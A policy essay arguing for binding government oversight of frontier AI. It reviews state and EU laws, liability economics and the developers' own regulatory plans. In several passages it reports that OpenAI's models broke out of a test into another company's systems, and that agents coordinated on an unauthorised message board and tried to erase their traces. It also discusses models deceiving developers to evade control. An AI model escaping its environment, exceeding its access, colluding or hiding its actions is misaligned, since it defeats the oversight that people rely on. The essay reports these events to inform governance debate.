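# The Case for Government Oversight of Frontier AI When Its Developers Warn of Catastrophe

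## What the developers have warned of, and what rules bind them today

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. The same model can write software, answer biology questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Training one takes so much computing power that only a small number of companies do it. These frontier developers include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Since 2023 the people who run them have said publicly that the technology could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. By the end of 2026 several of the developers were asking governments to regulate them by law.

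Many of the limits on frontier developers are still voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. Under binding oversight, a legislature sets the rules and someone other than the developer checks compliance, backed by penalties or the power to stop the developer. People disagree about whether a democratic state should impose such oversight. The firms' own request for rules complicates the matter, because a company may want them for the public's sake, for its own advantage, or for both.

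### The dangers, and how the law defines them

Proposals for regulation often cite four dangers. A model could find and exploit flaws in the software behind banks, hospitals or power grids. It could give someone with little training the expert help needed to make and spread a biological weapon. Its developer could lose control of it, so that it acts against the developer's wishes and nobody can correct it or shut it down. And AI systems could take over AI research itself, with each generation designing the next faster than people can check the work. This last danger is indirect, since automated research could bring on the other three before anyone has built defences.

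California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk more precisely. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI law, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion with no meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois later adopted the same definition.

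The definition has gaps. It appears to exclude a billion-dollar cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model, since only unsupervised attacks count. It also does not list automated AI research, although the largest developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally.

The three states' rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), a cutoff called a compute threshold. Running at a sustained quadrillion operations a second each, 30,000 chips would reach it in about 39 days. The total includes any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is legally a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that had more than $500 million in revenue the року before, counting its affiliates.

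### A ladder of oversight

Governments can intervene to very different degrees, with each stronger option taking more of the decision away from the developer.

1. Disclosure. The developer publishes how it looks for dangers and what it found. For example, a company releasing a new model posts a summary of its tests for help with biological weapons.
2. Incident reporting. The developer tells the authorities when something goes wrong. For example, a company informs a state office within three days that it lost control of a model and someone was hurt.
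3. Outside audit. An independent examiner checks the developer's work. For example, an auditing firm visits each year to find out whether staff really ran the safety tests that the company promised.
4. Power to block release. An official can keep a finished model off the market, much as a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine.
5. Power to block training. An official can forbid the developer to build the model at all, as a nuclear regulator can refuse permission to build a reactor.

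Disclosure, reporting and audit requirements give the government information but leave the company to decide whether to proceed, while a power to block lets the government make that decision. The difference between blocking release and blocking training also matters more for AI than the comparison with medicines suggests. A medicine has no effect while it sits in a warehouse, but a developer can use an unreleased model internally to write code and run experiments. Harm from loss of control or runaway automated research could therefore begin before release.

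### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for stronger forms of oversight when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts (2023), a research project that collected the companies' statements on regulation, reproduced his answers. When a senator asked which reforms he would choose, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and a set of safety tests, such as testing whether a model can copy itself out of its developer's computers. His written testimony suggested licensing or registration for both the "development and release" of the most capable models, which on a plain reading includes training. Altman would not endorse the six-month pause that an open letter had demanded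 that spring. He said there was not yet a reason to hold off training a new model, though he expected that a pause would be necessary at times.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of academics signed it. The statement proposed no policy, which is part of why so many people could sign it.

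The 2023 signatories were talking mostly about systems that did not exist yet, but the warnings of 2026 concern models that the companies already have or expect to have soon. In June Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about AI advancing faster than politics. He compared the pace of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. Over the previous four years, he observed, AI models had gone from hardly being able to write one sensible line of code to producing most of the code at the leading AI firms.

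Employees of competing companies followed with a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. More than 1,200 people had signed by the following day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind among them. The signatories said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they singled out the automation of AI research as the development they might need to slow.

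By September, Amodei (2026) had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks. He argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that protective work could catch up. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the direction.

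The most concentrated appeal came on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He proposed principles for legislation, including a government power to block training or release. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people, and Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. VandeHei and Allen noted that in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new law had followed.

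### What the law requires in December 2026

Three American states have already passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the European Union (EU) regulates the same companies through its AI Act of 2024.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Incident reporting |
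| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but report within 72 hours; file ownership details with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027 | Incident reporting |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Outside audit |
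| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; heavier duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test for and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Power to block release |

The start dates matter. In early December 2026 SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force.

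The main requirement of SB 53 is that each large developer write, publish and follow its own frontier AI framework. In it, the company explains how capable a model must be before it considers the model dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from internal use. California's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't publish its framework or keep to it. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and roughly every three months it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

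SB 53 makes a voluntary commitment enforceable but sets no standard for how good that commitment must be. A developer that finds its own framework too strict can loosen it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's legislators justified the law on the grounds that the major companies already published such frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The million-dollar penalty is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company that can incur it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones.

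The duty to report incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, counts as a "critical safety incident" under those headings only if someone dies or is injured. The other incidents that count are harm on the catastrophic scale and a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore never have to report a model that broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody.

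New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. The courts would have applied this prohibition, and developers would not have needed approval before releasing a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits the prohibition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety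 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the changes also removed the audit duty, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

New York's amended act still goes beyond the California model by creating an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The large developers must pay for the office, which can write further rules on reporting and publication. It may matter more than the fines, because a funded staff can learn what to ask for.

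California's bill had been weakened in the same way. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill's sponsors satisfied opponents by giving up independent audits from 2030, a lower revenue threshold of $100 million, and the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. In place of that power, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

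Illinois brought back the audit requirement in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual audit as the step beyond California's and New York's laws. Under the act, the auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have staff or contractors who understand the safety of frontier models, and gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Skipping the audit is itself a violation, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms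 that only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company did what its framework and the act require, not whether its AI is safe. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would probably pass.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

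Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider for refusing. The Commission has less power than a drug regulator, because providers don't need permission before releasing a model. Still, the European law is the only one of the four that lets a public authority take a model off the market on safety grounds. Its maximum fine is also much larger, and would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. None of the four laws lets anyone block training.

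### The federal government

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. It has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, agreeing to give access to major new models before and after release. The centre does some of the work of an outside auditor, but no statute requires a developer to hand over a model or to wait for the results before releasing it.

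The federal government has nonetheless held models back. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which limit the technologies that may go abroad. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan described the administration as restricting and releasing models selectively, "with few rules or transparency". In practice the government has used the fourth rung without any law that sets out when it should do so, what a developer must show, or who reviews the decision.

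Federal politicians have put more effort into pre-empting state AI laws, or overriding them with federal law, than into writing a national rule. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order could not itself cancel any state law, which takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Pritzker signed the Illinois act the following July.

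The states left room for a national rule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three acts let a developer meet the reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least roughly as strict as its own rule. Illinois also requires that the federal standard itself include independent audits.

Whether Congress will write an AI law is a more open question since Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. They take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, who followed Trump in dismissing calls for regulation, and that Democratic leaders had joined calls for a bill. Democrats could pass a bill in the House by simple majority, but Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding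 a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

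## The case for binding oversight, whatever the firms' motives

The public-interest case for binding oversight does not rely on trusting the companies that ask for it. In its strongest form it has three premises:

1. Frontier developers expose outsiders to a risk of catastrophe, and the threat of lawsuits gives the developers too little reason to reduce it.
2. Those outsiders never agreed to the risk, and they cannot vote out the executives who set its level.
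3. The developers' motives do not matter. If the companies mean their warnings, they are admitting that they endanger other people. If they don't mean them, the public needs independent tests to find out how dangerous the models are.

Supporters conclude that a democratic state should impose binding oversight, but they assume that catastrophe is a real possibility, which requires separate evidence. The three premises also support some forms of oversight more strongly than others, so someone could accept all three and still oppose giving the government power to block training.

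### Harm to outsiders

AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable models, while people with no choice in the matter bear most of the risk, according to a blog post at the Institute for Law & AI whose author is unusually hopeful about using lawsuits to govern AI. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. A government can make a company take account of it through liability, which lets victims sue after an accident, or through safety regulation, which requires precautions beforehand.

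In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal economist Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies broadly make this choice well, leaving everyday accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

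Companies' knowledge of their own risks is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A company that understands its risks can choose precautions to fit them. A regulator who knows only the average risk has to set one standard for everyone, which will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Developers have more information about frontier AI and have it earlier, as Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper on having developers argue in writing that a model is safe enough. Some of what developers' staff know would be hard to pass on even if the law required it.

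But a company can know more about its model than regulators do and still not know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and Buhl and colleagues note that experts disagree significantly about the risks. Governments also know more than AI companies about some of the dangers, such as how nuclear weapons work. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), considers companies that underestimate a danger the regulator understands better. Such companies take too little care even when they expect victims to sue, and a legal standard can correct the mistake.

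The company's ability to pay is where the case for regulation is strongest. Shavell's companion paper expresses the problem in a formula. Suppose that a company spends *x* on precautions, that this leaves a chance *p(x)* of an accident, and that the accident would do harm *h*. The best amount of care for society is the one that minimises:

*x + p(x) × h*

A company that worries only about lawsuits will instead minimise:

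*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *y* is what the company owns and *q* is the chance that victims sue it. The formula uses *min(h, y)*, the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because a court can't collect more than the company has. If the harm exceeds the assets, or if victims might not sue, the company takes too little care. Shavell remarked that even a large firm can often do more harm than it could pay for.

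For example, imagine a firm worth $1 trillion whose next model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm. A $20 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. Assume victims would certainly sue.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $20 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Average loss at a 1% chance | $200 billion | $10 billion |
| Average loss at a 0.5% chance | $100 billion | $5 billion |
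| Saving from the precaution | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Net result | $80 billion gain | $15 billion loss |

The firm declines the precaution because it would pay at most $5 billion for it. The firm would have to be worth $4 trillion for the full price to make financial sense. If victims had only a 50% chance of bringing a case, the precaution would save the firm $2.5 billion.

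Twenty trillion dollars, roughly two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year, is within the range of harms people are discussing. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the deaths alone would come to over $10 trillion.

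The example assumes that the precaution works. If the same $20 billion cut the chance only from 1% to 0.99%, society would save $2 billion, and a regulator who insisted on it would waste $18 billion. It is easier to show that firms will underspend on safety than to know which precautions are worth the money.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. He found little sign that the major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay what a court might order. A trillion-dollar firm could easily pay for $1 billion of property damage, the point at which California's definition of catastrophic risk starts, but no company could pay $20 trillion. For accidents between those sizes, Trout puts more weight on competition for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that costs one company a lot but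 benefits all its competitors.

In response to these problems, Trout proposes a law rather than trusting the market. It would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have a reason to monitor them. The scheme would itself be a form of binding oversight, with the insurer doing much of the checking. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the article.

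Ordinary insurance is unlikely to do this job by default. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a news report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), frontier AI is hard to insure because there is no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. If so, mandatory testing would also make liability work better by giving insurers a basis for their prices.

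Noema's article proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims. After a smaller accident, a court could charge the company for the catastrophe that the same carelessness might have caused. Suppose the firm in the example also has a 50% chance of a lesser accident, and the $20 billion precaution halves this chance too. If the award for the lesser accident were $80 billion, the precaution would save the firm an expected $20 billion on top of the $5 billion it already saves, so the firm would buy it.

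This works only if the smaller accident is likely enough and judges are willing to award such damages. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, the award in the example would be 80 times the compensation.

Developers might also avoid being sued altogether. Someone who uses a model's advice to make a pathogen may leave no evidence of which model helped. Trout adds that when many AI agents cause harm together, developers are unlikely to be liable under current law because it is hard to prove who caused what. The worst outcomes would leave no court to sue in. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that tort law, which lets people sue for such harms, acts after the event and can't prevent every harm.

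Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because a society pays for trials only when something goes wrong but pays inspectors every year. For frontier AI the saving is small. Buhl and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies build such models, so a single office could oversee all of them.

In Shavell's model, the best mix of liability and regulation depends on how strong the threat of lawsuits is. If companies could always pay and victims always sued, liability alone would be best. If the threat is very weak, society should rely on regulation alone. In between, it should use both, and it can set a looser standard than it would need without lawsuits, because they will push the riskiest companies to do more than the minimum. For frontier AI, this suggests relying on lawsuits for accidents that developers can pay for and requiring precautions against those they can't.

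Operators of nuclear reactors already need a licence and are also liable for accidents. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends copying the liability rules for AI. Developers alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, and victims would not have to prove negligence, but the law would cap their total liability. Trout argues that the cap would sacrifice less than it seems to, since a company's solvency already limits what it can pay.

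California has moved away from using liability to regulate AI. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, focused on making companies liable for harm from their AI systems (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Its successor, SB 53, dropped that focus.

### Who may choose the level of risk

Even if a developer could pay for any harm it caused, many people would still object to a chief executive deciding on their behalf that a 1% chance of catastrophe was worth taking. Compensation would not resolve their objection, which is to who made the decision.

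Philosophers have found it hard to say when one person may put another at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian Robert Nozick asked how likely a violation of someone's rights must be before imposing the risk of it is itself a violation. Forbidding every such risk would rule out much of ordinary life, including driving. Sven Ove Hansson argued in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that people have a right not to face risks from others' actions, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

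Driving plausibly passes Hansson's test because drivers endanger one another, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and elected legislatures set the speed limits. The argument that frontier AI passes is weaker. A farmer who never uses a chatbot may still benefit from AI, for example through better medicines. But the farmer poses no comparable danger to the developer, and no legislature has decided how much risk the developer may fairly impose in exchange for those benefits.

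American courts already distinguish between mutual and one-sided risks, according to *The Domain of Torts*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. The courts make anyone who imposes a one-sided risk for purely private benefit pay for the resulting harm, however large the benefit. They weigh costs against benefits only when the benefit is public. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it earns money for its developers but could also benefit the public by speeding up medical research.

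In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. By this standard, a conscientious chief executive does not solve the problem, because the public's safety would still depend on the executive's goodwill, and a successor might have less. Pettit held governments to the same standard. An official who can stop a model at will, with no published test or right of appeal, also has arbitrary power. The American government's informal interventions in the summer of 2026 are open to this criticism.

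Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, makes the political case for binding oversight in *The empty national AI policy framework*, a critique of the Trump administration's AI policy. "Power does not regulate itself," he writes. He argues that either those who wield the power of AI will write its rules, or democratic institutions answerable to the public will. His employer, the Washington think tank Brookings, published the critique and discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, Amazon and Meta, which the rules he supports would bind.

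One reply is that elected politicians have already decided. Congress could have regulated frontier AI at any time since 2023 and chose not to. This reply has some force, because the legitimacy argument is only about who should decide. If Congress debated the risk and voted for light rules, supporters of strict rules would have lost fairly.

But Congress has not held that vote, and silence is weak evidence of approval. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites a finding that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. A poll does not have the force of law, and people who support safety rules in general may oppose particular ones. Still, the finding makes it hard to claim that the public has quietly accepted the developers' judgment.

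A harder objection is that American oversight would give only American voters a say over a risk that most of the world shares. A Kenyan cannot vote out a US senator any more than the head of Anthropic. Oversight would still be an improvement, since more people would have a say than now, but the argument from consent ultimately points towards international rules. The same argument also supports remedies other than safety rules. A contributor to a Harvard University (2025) collection on AI regulation wants to shift power from technology companies to citizens by giving users control of their own data on social media, which would do little to prevent a cyberattack.

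*Radical Optionality* argues that market incentives are only an imperfect guide to the public interest, though it acknowledges that companies have strong reasons to avoid a disaster that would ruin their reputations and provoke harsh laws. Some people think companies can therefore hold themselves to account, but people who were never a company's customers cannot punish it by leaving, as customers can.

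An article in *City Journal*, a conservative policy magazine, argues that self-regulation is the best prospect for sensible rules. It compares today's anxieties with an 1881 complaint in *The Atlantic* that the railways had outgrown the government. The comparison shows that such fears are old, but not that self-regulation would address them. Six years after that complaint, Congress created a federal commission to regulate the railways.

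Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, said in October 2026 that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). She was responding to AI leaders who had signed what the press called a "constitution" for policing themselves.

Lawfare's article proposes a compromise based on American finance, where an industry body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. A similar arrangement for AI would use companies' knowledge, which is liability's main advantage in Shavell's framework, while leaving final decisions to a public authority. It would satisfy the legitimacy argument only if the agency could overrule the industry in practice.

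### Why the motives may not matter

VandeHei and Allen took the developers' appeals of 30 November 2026 as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. A more suspicious reader might see the appeals as an attempt to impress investors or burden smaller competitors with paperwork. If the argument that motives don't matter is right, the government has reason to act whichever reading is correct.

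Suppose the owner of a chemical plant tells the neighbours that a tank might explode. If the owner means it, the neighbours have grounds to demand protection, and the owner can hardly object that the danger is unproven. If the owner is exaggerating to get a government grant for a new tank, the neighbours still don't know whether the old one is safe, so they can reasonably ask for an inspector.

The inspector in the second case has no grounds to close the plant before looking at the tank. Likewise, if the developers are exaggerating, their warnings are not evidence that the models are dangerous. The government then has reason to require disclosure, incident reports and independent tests, which would reveal whether the models are dangerous, but no reason yet to block a model. Someone who thinks the warnings are marketing can consistently support the lower rungs and oppose the upper two.

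Sincere warnings support more than this, but less than many people assume, because an honest person can be wrong. Developers who work on a technology every day may overestimate its power or their ability to control it. If they are both sincere and right, the case for letting the government block a model is strong. But here too, only testing the models can show whether the developers are right.

A sceptic could object that a company's insincere warning is no evidence of danger, so it gives the government no more reason to test AI models than to test any other product. This is fair, and the argument needs some other reason to take the danger seriously, such as the concerns of independent researchers or past accidents. But it doesn't need strong evidence. If a testing programme cost $1 billion a year and the possible harm was $20 trillion, the programme would pay for itself by cutting the yearly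 chance of catastrophe by one in 20,000.

Testing would also be of limited use if nobody could act on the results. Suppose an examiner finds that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the developer releases it anyway. Congress could then pass a law, but probably not in time. A legislature could instead give an agency the power in advance to block any model that fails a published test. The test result would then justify blocking the model, whether or not its developers were sincere. This argument depends on the tests being good enough to justify stopping a model, and on trusting the agency to use them properly.

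Motives do matter in writing the rules. A company that honestly fears its technology may still propose the rules that suit it best. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for a US-led standards body working with other democracies. A Brookings article called the proposal obviously self-serving, but argued that such standards could, if properly implemented, go beyond the companies' interests and serve the public. Timothy Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, agrees that the country needs regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both articles treat the companies' support as a reason to examine the details of oversight rather than reject it.

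### Who makes the case, and what they ask for

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, Republican John Thune and Democrat Chuck Schumer, who were working on a federal framework for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, published the letter. The signatories included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, and also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, which have no particular stake in AI. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

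The signatories do not take the developers at their word. They argue that the companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They nonetheless share the view that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic risks, and ask Congress for three things:

- The government, and not the companies, should set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards".
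- Independent examiners should evaluate advanced models and how companies develop them, whether or not the companies agree.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states can add to, so that Congress does not replace strong state laws with a weaker national one.

The demand for government standards goes well beyond the three state laws, under which each large developer writes its own safety framework.

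Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is president of ARI, made a similar case the next day, based on the summer's break-in by OpenAI's models. Carson (2026) writes in *The people building the most powerful AI* that hundreds of AI agents took part, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and tried to erase the traces. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated afterwards, but at OpenAI's discretion and on its timetable, and OpenAI decided what they could examine.

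Voluntary testing is hard to trust if one suspects a company's motives, because the company can keep examiners away from a danger it wants to hide, or show them its most alarming results if it wants to exaggerate. Carson welcomed an offer from Amodei and Altman that September to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access, but asked whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on a promise.

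Carson wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, and to preserve the records. This would close the gap in SB 53 over break-ins that injure nobody. He also wants guaranteed access for independent auditors working alongside government examiners, and binding standards for high-risk internal tests. He argues that the most dangerous models are often those a company is still developing, so rules that begin at release come too late.

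Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House accord the companies signed in September leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company that can narrow an inspection whenever it becomes awkward is under little supervision. But Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* calls legislating while the technology is still changing both important and risky.

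Neither the coalition nor Carson explicitly asks for the government to have the power to block a model. Enforceable standards might imply that power, since fines alone may not stop a trillion-dollar company. But these critics explicitly ask for less than Amodei, who runs one of the companies they want to regulate.

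## What the developers themselves are asking for

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, modeled on an existing regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the three plans that July. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that certifies aircraft. Hassabis chose FINRA, the stockbrokers' industry body, and Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

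These bodies have very different powers. The FAA can ground a plane. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, but the industry funds it and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. The IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council but can't shut down a reactor.

### Anthropic's plan of June 2026

Amodei used to ask for much less. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work. He therefore supported disclosure laws such as SB 53, expecting that legislators would later learn from the disclosures what to regulate.

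Amodei says the risks are now clear enough to regulate directly. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's summary of its policy proposals, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. This is strong evidence about cyberattacks but weaker evidence about the dangers Amodei places in the future. He believes that biological risks may follow soon and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind.

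The rules in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet, which escape most duties under the state laws. The compute threshold is a tenth of the states' figure and is disputed.

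Oversight would work in four steps:

1. The developer tests its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. It publishes a summary of the results, and at least every six months it publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including any substantially riskier ones that it uses only internally.
2. An independent evaluator examines the most capable models and the unredacted reports. It then publishes a review, which must state whether it disagrees with the developer about the level of risk.
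3. A government agency reads all of this and looks for specific violations. These are missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
4. If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines or stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixes the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict models already in use.

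Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to sue and let a court decide, with temporary orders available in an emergency. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly.

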